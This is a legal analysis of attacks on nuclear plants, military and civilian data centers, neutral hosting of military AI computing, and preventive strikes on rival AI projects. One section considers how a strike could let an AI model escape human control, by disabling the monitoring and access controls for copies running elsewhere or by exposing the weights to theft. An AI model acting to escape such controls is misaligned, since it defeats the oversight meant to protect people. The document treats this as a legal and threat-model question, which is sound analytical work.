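### Zaporizhzhia and Bushehr

The war in Ukraine tests the treaty rule, because both Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. Russian forces have occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, since March 2022. Muthukumar lists repeated shelling and losses of outside power, damage to radiation monitors, pressure on the staff and a military presence near the reactors. He also mentions the destruction of the Kakhovka dam, a type of structure that Article 56 names.

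No strike at Zaporizhzhia has caused a catastrophic release. But a reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even after it shuts down, so an attacker can endanger it without hitting the reactor building. Article 56 is easiest to apply to a single strike on a known target and much less useful against a gradual loss of power, staff and monitoring, in which no single attack may seem capable of causing a disaster. The presence of troops near the reactors also suggests that the duty to keep military objectives away has had little effect, unless the troops were there only to defend the plant.

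Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power plant, is a test case for customary law. According to El Balad's Arabic news report *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية تحذر من خطر وقوع حادث نووي*, a projectile destroyed a building about 350 meters from the reactor on March 18, 2026. More strikes followed nearby the next week. Anadolu Agency's *UN nuclear watchdog warns strikes near Iran plant risk ‘major radiological accident’* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), warned that an attack on the site could cause a major radiological accident affecting "a large area in Iran and beyond".

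A fragment from another strike killed one of the plant's guards, but radiation levels did not rise. The Standard's *IAEA says strikes near Iran nuclear power plant 'must stop'* reports that one strike hit 75 meters from the plant's perimeter. After the latest strike, 198 workers left and about 100 Russian staff remained. Zeith and Giorgou list shortages of trained staff among the ways fighting can lead to an accident, so the workers' departure is also a safety concern.

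The Standard says attackers had targeted the plant four times. But Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026) reports that in July, when the United States and Iran were fighting again, Grossi said the IAEA had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on the plant. Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026), reporting the same remarks, says the agency had noticed attacks only in the vicinity. The difference matters less than it might seem, because Rule 42 and Article 56 both cover attacks near a plant.

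The attackers at Bushehr may have avoided a release by choosing precise weapons and safe angles, or they may have been lucky. Muthukumar argues that the legal question is whether the attacker responsibly assessed the risk beforehand. He wants attackers to document this assessment before any operation near a high-risk plant, covering possible release routes and alternatives to the attack. No treaty requires such a document, but an attacker without one would struggle to show that it had taken the risk seriously.

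No belligerent in either war has so far deliberately destroyed a working power reactor. Both the law and the risk of radiation drifting over the attacker's own troops and allies may have contributed to this restraint.

### A data center beside a reactor

Amazon has a data center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which can produce about 2,500 megawatts. In June 2025 the plant's main owner, Talen Energy, announced an agreement to supply Amazon with up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042, with deliveries due to reach that level by 2032. The campus was originally going to take its power directly from the plant, but under the new agreement the electricity travels over the public grid, a change Talen planned for spring 2026.

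The treaty rule would not apply to an attack on Susquehanna, but a hypothetical war between two parties to the Protocol, with the same arrangement, shows what the rule would add.

If a data center campus next to a nuclear reactor has no military use, it is already protected as a civilian object, and the reactor is only an additional reason not to attack it. The rule on military objectives near nuclear plants matters once an army uses the campus. Suppose the army runs a targeting model in a hall 400 meters from the reactor. The attacker may not bomb the hall if the attack might cause a release of radioactive material and severe civilian losses.

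The risk depends on the weapons used and the plant's electrical connections, as well as the distance. A small missile might damage only the hall, while several large bombs might also damage the plant's cooling system or tanks of used fuel. A data center that takes power directly from a plant may share a substation with it. If that substation connects the reactor to outside electricity, bombing it could both stop the army's computers and cut off the cooling pumps' normal power supply.

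A cyber operation that disables only the army's servers would probably remain lawful, because it creates no danger of releasing radioactive material. The attacker would need to be confident that the malicious code could not reach the plant's control system. Muthukumar recommends reversible methods near reactors when they can achieve the same military effect at much lower risk. Temporarily shutting down the hall would fit that recommendation.

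If neither a cyber operation nor a small missile would work, the attacker could rely on the exception. A hall used every day to select targets probably gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations. The attacker would still have to show that an attack was the only feasible way to end that support, and satisfy the proportionality rule, counting possible radiation deaths.

So a military data center may have more protection near a reactor than it would elsewhere. Article 56 is meant to prevent armies from exploiting this, but it only requires them to "endeavour" to avoid placing military objectives nearby.

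**Cyber units and nuclear facilities.** Lasley (2025) argues in the *Wisconsin International Law Journal* that states forfeit the protection of nuclear facilities if they develop malicious cyber weapons on the same computer infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with Article 56 if the facility is a power station, because the station can lose protection only through the electricity it supplies. Sofaer criticized Article 56 for this limit, noting that a plant could make plutonium for nuclear weapons and keep its protection. A cyber unit's server hall might become a target, but the hall's work would not remove the special protection of the reactor beside it.

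Lasley also argues that such states must protect their nuclear facilities against cyberattack under Article 58, which covers the defender's precautions. This is easier to accept, because a state that puts cyber weapons on a network connected to a reactor gives the enemy a reason to break into the network, even if it has no wish to damage the reactor.

### A reactor that powers a military data center

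An attacker might bomb the reactor to cut off the data center's electricity instead of attacking the data center itself. The law allows this only if the reactor's power gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking the reactor is the only feasible way to end that support.

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor supplies a campus over a dedicated line, and an army's hall there uses 10 megawatts. Zeith and Giorgou measure significance by the effect on the military operation, so that power could be significant if the hall runs the army's only targeting model, even though it is one percent of the reactor's output. The support would also be regular if the reactor supplied the hall every day.

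Whether the support is direct may depend on what the computers do. Power for computers used to select that night's targets contributes to operations almost immediately. Power for training a model is closer to power for an arms factory, because soldiers cannot use the model until it has been trained and installed. On Zeith and Giorgou's reading, supplying power for training would not be direct support. Under the negotiating history that Sofaer cited, the reactor might lose its protection if the model was for the defense ministry. The same history treats "civilian goods which may also be used by the armed forces" differently, so the reactor would not lose its protection for powering the training of a general commercial model that the army later adopted.

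However the plant is connected to the data center, the attacker will also find it hard to meet both conditions. A private line makes it easy to prove where the electricity goes, but the attacker could destroy the line instead of the plant. Zeith and Giorgou mention disabling part of the distribution network as one alternative to attacking a plant. If the power travels over a pooled grid, as Talen planned for Amazon, there may be no single line to cut, but on their reading the reactor no longer gives direct support.

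Bombing the reactor might not stop the computers. The campus may also have a grid connection, and if diesel generators can run the army's 10-megawatt hall for two days, losing the reactor will not interrupt targeting during that time. An attacker that can reach the reactor can often reach the hall too, so it would have to explain why destroying the hall was not feasible.

The American view drops these conditions and applies only distinction, proportionality and precautions. This would rarely change the result for an operating reactor in a populated area, because the possible deaths from radiation would outweigh the military advantage of disabling most data halls. The American view might allow an attack on a reactor far from any town if its power supported one decisive military system. Article 56 would still prohibit that attack if severe civilian losses were possible and the attacker had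 another way to stop the system.

### Could an AI system itself be a dangerous force?

A defender of frontier data centers might argue that the law should treat a secure data center like a dam. An attack on a dam could release water that drowns a city, and an attack on the data center might allow an AI system to escape human control, which could kill many people.

Article 56 protects only the installations it lists, which is an immediate problem for extending it to data centers. It does not even cover research reactors, which contain radioactive material, so it is hard to see how it could cover a server hall that contains none. Zeith and Giorgou note that the ICRC recommends applying the rules to chemical plants and petroleum refineries as well. But those sites contain substances that can burn or poison people when a bomb breaks a tank, and even for these sites, the ICRC does not claim that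 the text already applies. The Pentagon's *Manual* mentions factories for weapons of mass destruction alongside dams and nuclear plants, but applies the ordinary targeting rules to all of them.

For the analogy to hold, an attack on a data center would also have to be capable of causing a release. Bombing a dam removes the wall that holds the water back, whereas bombing a data center normally destroys the computers that run the model. If all the copies were in the destroyed building and none could leave it, there would be no release. The defender would therefore need to explain how a strike could cause one. For example, the building might house the monitoring and access controls for copies of the model running elsewhere, which might be able to act without restriction once the controls failed. Or the strike might disable the site's security and let someone steal the weights.

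The release would also have to be capable of causing severe losses among civilians. Engineers can estimate how much radioactive material a reactor contains and where the wind might carry it. For an escaped model, they would need evidence of what it could do, what it could access and how quickly people could stop it, not just a general claim that advanced AI is dangerous. If the harm required a criminal to obtain the model, use it to design a weapon, then build and release that weapon, the losses would depend on several human decisions after the strike.

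Muthukumar would judge each nuclear facility by the harm that damage to it could cause, rather than by its label. He proposes this as a way to interpret existing duties, and lower-risk sites would remain under the ordinary rules. The approach helps the defender of a data center less than it might seem to, because his examples are all nuclear and the same method would require the data center's operator to prove a specific hazard.

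The analogy could also help the attacker. Destroying the only copy of a dangerous model might prevent the harm it threatened, whereas bombing a dam does not make the water behind it safer. The more dangerous the defender says the model is, the more easily a rival government can present an attack as a safety measure.

The ordinary proportionality rule already covers part of the concern. If an attacker can foresee that a strike will let a dangerous model escape and that people will die as a result, those deaths count against the strike. Treating data centers like dams and nuclear plants would add an almost absolute ban on attacks, whatever the military advantage. States could create such a ban by agreement, and Article 56(6) urges them to make further agreements on objects containing dangerous forces. They would first have to decide that AI systems belong in that category.

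### Water supplies, hospitals and air-raid warnings

Article 54 of the Protocol protects objects that civilians need to survive. Its list is open, since the words "such as" introduce foodstuffs, crops and drinking water installations. The control servers of a desalination plant could arguably be part of a drinking water installation, at least if the plant cannot run without them. But the article prohibits attacks made for the specific purpose of denying people food or water, so it would cover an attack on the servers meant to deny a city water, but not normally an attack on a shared cloud site meant to stop a military model, even if the water system also failed.

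Even when an army uses such an object in direct support of military action, Article 54(3) prohibits an attack that may be expected to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move away. If a court accepted the control servers as part of the water installation, that limit would apply even to a useful military target. The United States accepts that starving civilians is prohibited as a method of warfare, but the Pentagon doubts that all the details of Article 54 are customary law, as Richard reports.

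The protection of medical units could cover a hospital's own server room. A medical unit must be devoted exclusively to medical purposes, so a commercial building that serves hundreds of customers does not become one because a hospital rents one of its halls. France's position, which extends protection to the digital services that hospitals need, would give the hospital's data and software a better claim to protection than the building. Even a real medical unit can lose its protection if it is used for harmful acts outside its humanitarian function, normally after a warning with a reasonable time limit.

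The Protocol's rules on civil defense may protect some of the Ukrainian sites. Article 61 lists warning civilians as a civil defense task, and Article 62 prohibits the enemy from destroying objects used for such tasks. A server used only for air-raid alerts is therefore plausibly entitled to special protection. The case is much weaker for a whole data center that carries alerts along with ordinary internet traffic, and the building can still become a military objective if an army uses another hall.

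## Data centers hosted in third countries

An army can use a commercial cloud to run its software in a country that has no part in its war. An enemy that wants to bomb the data center there faces two separate legal questions, which people often merge in public arguments. The first is whether the building is a military objective under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, and the answer does not depend on which country the building is in. The second is whether the enemy may use force on the host's territory at all, which depends on the UN Charter and on the law of neutrality, which governs relations between the parties to a war and the states outside it.

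| The data center | The host is neutral | The host is a party to the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian object | No attack | No attack |
| Military objective | No attack, unless the host fails to stop the forbidden military use and the attacker meets several further conditions | Attack possible, subject to proportionality and precautions |

Cloud companies routinely move work across borders, so an army's computing may be spread over several neutral states. UNIDIR warns that a belligerent might then feel compelled to strike far from the fighting, which could draw more countries into the war. The law of neutrality is meant to prevent wars from spreading in this way.

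### The 1907 rules

The main treaty is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), usually called Hague Convention V. Article 1 makes neutral territory inviolable, and Article 2 forbids belligerents to move troops or convoys of munitions across it. Article 3 forbids them to set up a wireless station "or other apparatus" there to communicate with their forces, or to use one that they built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public. Article 5 requires the neutral state to prevent all of these acts on its territory.

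A neutral state does not have to stop its companies from exporting arms to a belligerent (Article 7) or stop belligerents from using telegraph and telephone cables, whoever owns them (Article 8). If it restricts either, it must treat both sides alike and make sure that the cable companies do the same (Article 9).

The convention applies only if every belligerent has joined it, but Nasu (2020), in *The Laws of Neutrality in the Interconnected World*, reports that most of its content also counts as customary law. The 1907 rules forbid a neutral government to arm a belligerent but let private traders do so. Nasu doubts that the assumption behind this distinction still holds, because many governments now license exports of arms and sensitive technology, so a private sale often has official approval.

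*The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) recounts that Britain cut Germany's only transatlantic telegraph cable in the First World War, and that Germany then sent its messages through neutral Sweden. Sweden disguised the messages under a Swedish code, which went beyond leaving a public cable open. Britain found out, protested and slowed all Swedish traffic, but it tolerated the messages when they took a longer route.

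### Does rented computing resemble a telegraph?

A data center carries messages, as a telegraph did, but it also stores information and produces new information.

Lawyers mostly agree that belligerents may send communications through a neutral state's networks. According to Nasu, a majority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts extended the exception for public telegraphs to cyber communication systems. CCDCOE's *Neutrality* reproduces France's position, which goes further and holds that even routing a cyberattack through a neutral country's network does not breach neutrality if it has no effect on that country. The United States generally accepts the use of publicly available communications infrastructure. Denmark is stricter, assuming that belligerents may not use infrastructure in a neutral state "to engage in acts of war".

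States broadly agree that a belligerent may not conduct cyber operations from installations on neutral soil, a position held by France, Switzerland and several other states. Israel, however, has expressed doubt about how the inviolability of territory would apply to cyber operations at all.

The best argument for letting an army rent chips in a neutral country to run a targeting model relies on Article 7 of the 1907 Hague Convention V. If the neutral country's companies may sell the army rifles, it seems odd that they may not sell it computing time. But the rifles leave the country before anyone fires them, while the computing takes place on neutral territory throughout the operation. Article 7 covers "export or transport", and a rented server is neither exported nor transported.

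In 1999 the Pentagon's Office of General Counsel considered the comparison with telegraphs and found nothing in the convention to suggest that the exception covers "systems that generate information, rather than merely relay communications". A language model that ranks targets generates information. Czechia took a similar position in 2024, stating that a neutral state may not let a belligerent use *any* cyber infrastructure on its territory for military purposes, except public, openly accessible networks such as the internet. A rented cloud server is not an open network in that sense, even though cloud companies will rent to almost anyone.

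None of the positions that CCDCOE collects deals with AI models, so the answer has to be inferred from the purpose of the rules. An army's e-mail passing through a neutral data center is similar to a telegram. A backup of its personnel files is less similar, but storing it there does little to bring the war to the host's territory. A model that selects targets does the work of a military staff, and a neutral state could hardly let a belligerent's targeting staff rent offices in its capital. The stricter reading is therefore more convincing for targeting, although no court or treaty has confirmed it.

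A campus in a neutral country might train a model for a belligerent's drones and send the weights abroad. Article 7 fits this case better, because the product leaves the country. Nasu asks whether transmitting data alone can count as exporting arms, and the question is legally unsettled. A companion convention on naval war sets a stricter rule for ships: a neutral state must use the means it has to prevent anyone from fitting out a warship in its ports for use against a state with which it is at peace. Ready-to-use malware resembles such a ship, while model weights that still need the army's own drones and computers are more like an exported component.

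A defender can protect civilians by separating military from civilian computing, but on neutral territory this precaution makes the breach of neutrality clearer. A data hall that an army builds in a neutral country and closes to the public comes near to what Article 3 forbids. A shared cloud site fits the exception for public services better, but it puts bank and hospital systems beside the army's servers. The army can avoid both problems by keeping its military computing in its own country.

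### Helping the victim of aggression

Some states and lawyers accept a doctrine of "qualified neutrality", under which an outside state may favor the victim of an illegal war while staying out of the fighting. If this doctrine is part of the law, a host state may supply computing to the victim without breaching any duty, and the aggressor gains no right to respond.

Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, argues that every outside state is neutral by default in a war between states, even if it thinks one side is fighting illegally. A state may depart from its neutral duties only if the UN Charter requires it or a recognized legal excuse for the breach applies. She argues that neutrality law also covers low-level military help, in some cases including cyber defense intelligence shared by private companies. Other scholars hold that neutrality has been optional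 since 1945.

The United States accepts qualified neutrality in its military manual. Pearce Clancy, whom Tang cites, calls the United States an outlier and says it has not relied on the idea to justify any breach of neutrality since the Second World War. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the idea new support. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who in 2007 had found no basis for "benevolent neutrality", called the invasion a "game changer".

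In practice, it is hard to identify the aggressor. In the Falklands War and the Iran–Iraq War, both sides claimed to be acting in self-defense. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* quotes the view that the idea works only when the UN Security Council has named an aggressor in a binding decision, and Russia can veto any such decision about Ukraine. Some governments favor the idea because of Ukraine, but a state that saw Iran as the victim of the American and Israeli attack of February 28, 2026, could use the same argument to host Iranian targeting software.

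This dispute concerns the host's duties. Even if the host violates neutrality, its civilian data centers do not become military objectives as a result.

### When the enemy may act on neutral territory

The host breaches its duty only if it knows, or should know, what a belligerent is doing. Costa Rica calls this a duty of due diligence, limited by the means reasonably available. Austria adds that knowing everything on a country's networks at all times would require excessive monitoring, which might violate human rights. The Netherlands sets itself a stricter standard of "constant vigilance", good intelligence and a permanent capability to scan. The rule is firmer at sea, where IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) requires a neutral state to use surveillance, as far as its means allow, to prevent violations in its waters. However, a warship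 is easier to detect than a cloud customer's targeting model, which looks like any other encrypted work.

If the host does not stop the violation, the injured belligerent may act, but under the same manual's rule for neutral waters it must first notify the host and give it a reasonable time to end the violation. The belligerent may skip that step only if the violation seriously and immediately threatens its security, no feasible and timely alternative exists, and its response is necessary to deal with the threat.

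The reasonable time a host has to end a violation could be short for a data center. If the belligerent identifies the building and the customer, the host can order the company to close the account the same day, which would make a strike unnecessary. The enemy may move its model elsewhere after such a warning, but the violation ends if the model leaves neutral territory. A belligerent will therefore seldom be able to show that it had to bomb a commercial cloud site in a cooperative country. The case is harder if the host refuses or stalls, or if the enemy's own soldiers control the servers.

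Even if the host refuses to stop the enemy's use of its data centers, the 1907 rules alone do not justify force there, because they predate the UN Charter. CCDCOE notes that forceful measures on neutral territory must also comply with the Charter. A host that tolerates an enemy's rented servers has not obviously committed an armed attack, so self-defense against the host is a doubtful justification. The belligerent might argue that its right of self-defense against the enemy extends to the place the enemy operates from, but many states would dispute that. Even if the Charter permits force, the attack must still comply with all of targeting law, starting with the definition of a military objective.

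A belligerent can also harm neutral states by bombing a data center on enemy soil. According to DIESL, taxi and food-delivery apps failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after Ukraine's strikes on Yandex. DIESL also estimates that about 11 percent of public-sector domains in Tajikistan used Yandex for e-mail in 2025. France says that belligerents must not cause harmful effects to digital infrastructure on neutral territory. The *Tallinn Manual* experts would judge foreseeable effects case by case and thought states would be unlikely to let trivial effects rule out an otherwise lawful attack. The loss of a taxi app is trivial, but a government ministry that lost its files for a month would have a stronger complaint, even though its own computers would be undamaged.

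### The Emirates and Bahrain

According to Just Security, Iran's bombardment of February 28 began an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain. If so, the two host countries were no longer neutral when drones reached Amazon's data centers there on March 1, so neutrality no longer protected the sites.

This seems to let an attacker partly escape the law of neutrality by violating it on a large enough scale. The first bombardment can still breach the law of neutrality and the Charter, and a civilian data center remains civilian when its host enters a war. But the host's entry widens the range of military customers that matter. Before February 28, only American or Israeli use of a data center in Dubai could have helped make it a military objective in Iran's war with those two states. Afterwards, work for the Emirates' own armed forces could do so as well.

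Under Article 10 of Hague Convention V, a neutral state that uses force to resist a violation of its neutrality commits no hostile act, so shooting down drones over Dubai would not have ended the Emirates' neutrality. Austria holds that a neutral state's obligations lapse once it becomes the victim of an armed attack. On that view, the Emirates could allow American forces to use its data centers after February 28 without breaching neutrality. Iran could then argue much more easily that any building those forces used for targeting was a military objective.

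Klonowska and Schmitt note that if Iran had attacked only American bases, the attacks might instead have raised the question of what a belligerent may do to an enemy on neutral territory. A data hall on an American base in Bahrain would be a military objective if it were used to direct strikes on Iran, and Bahrain's tolerance of that use would be hard to reconcile with Article 5. Iran would still have had to warn Bahrain first, or show that the threat left no time for a warning. A host can try to avoid being attacked by forbidding the offensive use of its territory. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, observed during the 2026 war that the other side might attack such a host anyway, simply because foreign forces are there.

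### Israeli intelligence on servers in the Netherlands

Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. This is a clearer test of how neutrality law applies to a host country, because nobody attacked the Netherlands. But neutrality law covers only armed conflicts between states, and lawyers dispute whether the war in Gaza is one, so the Netherlands may have had no duties of neutrality.

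If, however, Israel had used the same servers to choose targets in Iran, the data center could have been a military objective, but Iran still could not lawfully have bombed it without taking the steps described above. Iran could have written to the Dutch government, which has said that it can protect its neutrality by impeding belligerents' use of systems on Dutch territory.

The Dutch government has also said that a neutral state may not deny one side access to its systems while allowing the other. Microsoft itself cut off the unit in October 2025, but Article 9 requires the neutral state to hold cable companies to the same impartial standard. A rule that named Israel and exempted Iran would not meet that standard, but one that barred every belligerent from using the service for targeting would, even if only one belligerent was a customer. As Nasu explains, impartiality does not require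 restrictions to affect both sides equally.

The episode also supports the view that force is seldom necessary, since the military use ended without anyone damaging a server.

### Ukrainian data abroad and data embassies

According to DIESL, Ukraine urgently moved core government systems to American cloud providers in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and its largest bank reportedly did the same. Most of this data is clearly civilian. A land register or bank ledger stored in another country is protected from bombing in two ways. The building that holds it is normally a civilian object, and if the host country is neutral, its territory is inviolable.

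RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, runs on the public cloud, but does not say in which country. If a data center in a state outside the war runs Delta, Russia would probably have a strong argument that the building is a military objective. Russia would then have to show that the host was breaching its duties. It might succeed on Tang's view, but supporters of qualified neutrality would answer that the host is allowed to help the victim of an invasion. Whichever view is right, Russia would need a basis in the UN Charter for bombing a country that had not attacked it.

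Ukraine's data is also safer abroad because an attack on the host country could bring it and its allies into the war. DIESL concludes that a government needs allies it can trust before it puts live systems or backups on their territory. It leaves open whether the Russian state relies on Chinese cloud services. If Russia ran targeting software in China, Ukraine would face the same legal barriers to attacking it.

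A "data embassy" is a more formal way of hosting data abroad. Estonia, which RUSI cites as an example of resilience, keeps copies of essential state data in a Luxembourg government data center under a 2017 agreement between the two countries. The agreement makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's police may not enter or search them without Estonia's consent, and its courts may not have the servers seized, even at a creditor's request.

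The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg does not legally protect the data center from attack by a third state, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. An enemy of Estonia would have to respect the building because it is a civilian object and, if Luxembourg were neutral, because it stands on neutral territory. The land remains Luxembourg's territory, and calling the building an embassy does not strengthen either protection.

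Inviolability can be a problem for a neutral host, which must stop forbidden uses that it knows or should know about. If the host has promised not to enter the server room, it cannot easily check whether its guest has started running military software there. A future agreement could solve this by limiting the premises to civilian data and allowing an agreed auditor to verify compliance.

### Large AI campuses in the Gulf

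Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi campus that Iran threatened, is the largest test of these rules. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, March 2026) described it as a 5-gigawatt AI campus under construction, part of a US-Emirati partnership that President Trump announced in May 2025. At that size it would use about four times as much power as the computing hardware at Colossus 2.

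American involvement does not make the campus an American target. Under the Czech position, infrastructure on neutral territory keeps its neutral character whatever its owners' nationality, as long as no belligerent uses it to fight. Conversely, neutral ownership gives little protection to property in a war zone. Abuwasel discusses a 1923 award in which a tribunal refused to compensate a British company whose cables American forces had cut during the 1898 war with Spain. The company had been obliged to carry official Spanish messages. Abuwasel infers that companies have almost no prospect of recovering damages for the 2026 strikes. That inference is legally too broad for strikes on buildings with no military use, because the award concerned *legitimate* acts of war. Collecting money from Iran would be hard in any case.

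The campus's legal protection depends largely on the host state. If the Emirates is neutral and the campus trains commercial models, an attack is unlawful both because the campus is a civilian object and because the attack violates neutral territory. If American forces start running targeting software there, the campus may lose its protection as a civilian object, but an attack would still violate neutral territory while the Emirates can still be asked to stop them. If the Emirates is itself at war with the attacker, as it was with Iran in March 2026, only the ordinary rules on targeting protect the campus.

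The United States requires special authorization to store military data at a commercial site abroad that is not on a base, which makes military use of such a site less likely. In Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt expect officials to hesitate before granting that authorization for classified data. An attacker therefore needs specific evidence before concluding that a commercial campus in Abu Dhabi holds American military data. However, an authorization could be secret, so the rule does not prove that the campus holds none.

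As a side effect, the rule favors putting server halls on American bases. This is better for civilians who would otherwise share a building with the servers, but when the base is in a neutral country, the arrangement fits Article 3 worse than any other and weakens the host's claim to be neutral.

The American rule also does not cover the host country's own army. According to Abuwasel, Gulf governments increasingly require sensitive public data to stay inside their borders, and defense contractors bidding for government work must also host their data locally. A Gulf data center is therefore probably more likely to hold the host's military data than the Pentagon's. That gives a foreign belligerent no reason to attack while the host is neutral, but it becomes relevant if the host enters the war.

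Impartiality would also be difficult, because American sanctions make it hard to imagine Iran renting chips at a campus built in partnership with the United States. If the Emirates wanted to remain neutral in another war between the two countries, it would be safest to bar both armed forces from the campus and write the ban into the operators' contracts before the fighting started. The 1907 rules give private companies more freedom than states, so if a state-owned company sold computing to American forces, Iran could call the sale military support by the Emirati government itself.

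## Strikes to stop a rival's AI project before any war

A government might want to destroy a foreign AI training campus in peacetime. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state seemed close to building a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals might fear that it would soon dominate them or lose control of the system. The paper predicts that they would disable the project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or by striking the data centers, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

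Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists possible attacks in order of severity. The list starts with cyberattacks on training runs, includes covert damage to power connections, the assassination of researchers and missile strikes, and ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across much of the United States. A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also discusses sabotage and bombing, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, calls bombing the most dangerous option.

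### The ban on force

In peacetime the UN Charter applies first. Article 2(4) bans the use of force, with two exceptions that the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* explains. The Security Council can authorize force under Chapter VII, and a state can defend itself against an armed attack under Article 51. The United States, China and Russia can each veto an authorization, so a state that wants to bomb a data center in one of those countries has to rely on self-defense.

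Because the strike would start an armed conflict, the attacker needs separate justifications for using force against the other state and for targeting the data center.

Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force, and the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if the force it announces would be unlawful. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes that states signal in advance which AI activities would provoke sabotage. A government that promised to bomb a rival's data center if a training run went ahead could therefore violate Article 2(4) before any attack. Stokes's report is not such a threat, because a think tank does not speak for a state. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers* nevertheless called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism".

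### How early a state may defend itself

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be an act of war, and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defense. But Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model destroys nothing abroad, even if its owner hopes to use it to win every future war. Training is closer to an arms buildup. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted.

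The attacker must therefore argue that the project will lead to an armed attack and that a state may use force before that attack begins. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) describes three readings of how early a state may act. The narrowest follows the words of Article 51 and allows force only once an attack is in progress.

A more permissive reading comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This standard allows a state to act against an attack that is about to begin, but a strike on a model with four months of training left falls far short of it.

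The widest reading drops the requirement that the attack be near in time. Schmitt proposed it in 2003 and restates it in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this reading, a state may strike if its enemy intends to attack and has the capability, and the state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* explains that supporters developed the idea with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction in mind, because waiting for such an attack could be catastrophic. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* argues for considering whether force is necessary, rather than timing alone. It mentions a state that claimed it had to act before its adversary achieved "strategic immunity", and governments might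 fear something similar from a superintelligence.

Opinio Juris counts at most four states that support this reading: the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel. It contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers said in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". The ministers condemned "pre-emptive attack" but did not mention the last-window test, so the comparison is less exact than it looks. Still, four states cannot change a customary rule over the objections of most of the others.

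Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift as governments come to understand the danger. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) why that would be difficult. States widely accept the ban on force as a peremptory norm, the highest kind of rule in international law, so nearly all states would have to support a new right to destroy dangerous weapons programs.

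### The Osirak precedent

On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, and claimed anticipatory self-defense. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the Security Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, called on Israel to refrain from further attacks and threats, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. All 15 members voted in favor, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

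Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the closest precedent for bombing an unfinished AI system, because Israel feared what the reactor would later make possible. UN Security Council Resolution 487 condemned the strike. It also recognized every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes, which the owner of a commercial data center could cite.

The Council noted that Iraq had accepted international safeguards on its nuclear work and that the IAEA had found them satisfactory. An attacker would point out that no comparable agency inspects AI projects, so a developer would have no such record to show. But the absence of inspections is not evidence of a coming attack. The attacker's better argument is that the resolution does not specify how imminent an armed attack must be, so it does not expressly reject the last-window reading.

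Reactions to later strikes were milder. Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 caused little public outcry, which Gill attributes to secrecy on both sides. After Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defense, according to Just Security. Gill says that silence and expressions of "understanding" do not show that states accept a new rule.

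He does think states may tolerate some unlawful force, and suggests the naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's Kosovo campaign in 1999 as examples. In those cases, he says, a negotiated settlement was almost impossible and the force was no greater than the emergency required. States might also tolerate a single strike on one AI campus after talks had collapsed, though it would still be illegal.

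### What an attacker would have to show about an unfinished AI system

Even on the last-window reading, the attacker must first show that the rival intends to attack, not just that it has a technical lead. Völkerrechtsblog describes the required intent as an irrevocable commitment. Schmitt could cite Iran's 25 years of threats against Israel, and he argued that a government making such threats should bear the risk that others believe them. An AI company's prediction that its lead will last is not a threat of that kind.

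Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, could not rely on American promises to use a superintelligence peacefully. They are probably right, but distrusting a rival does not prove that the rival has decided to attack. The United States and China distrust each other, so if distrust were enough to justify a strike, each could claim a right to bomb the other's data centers.

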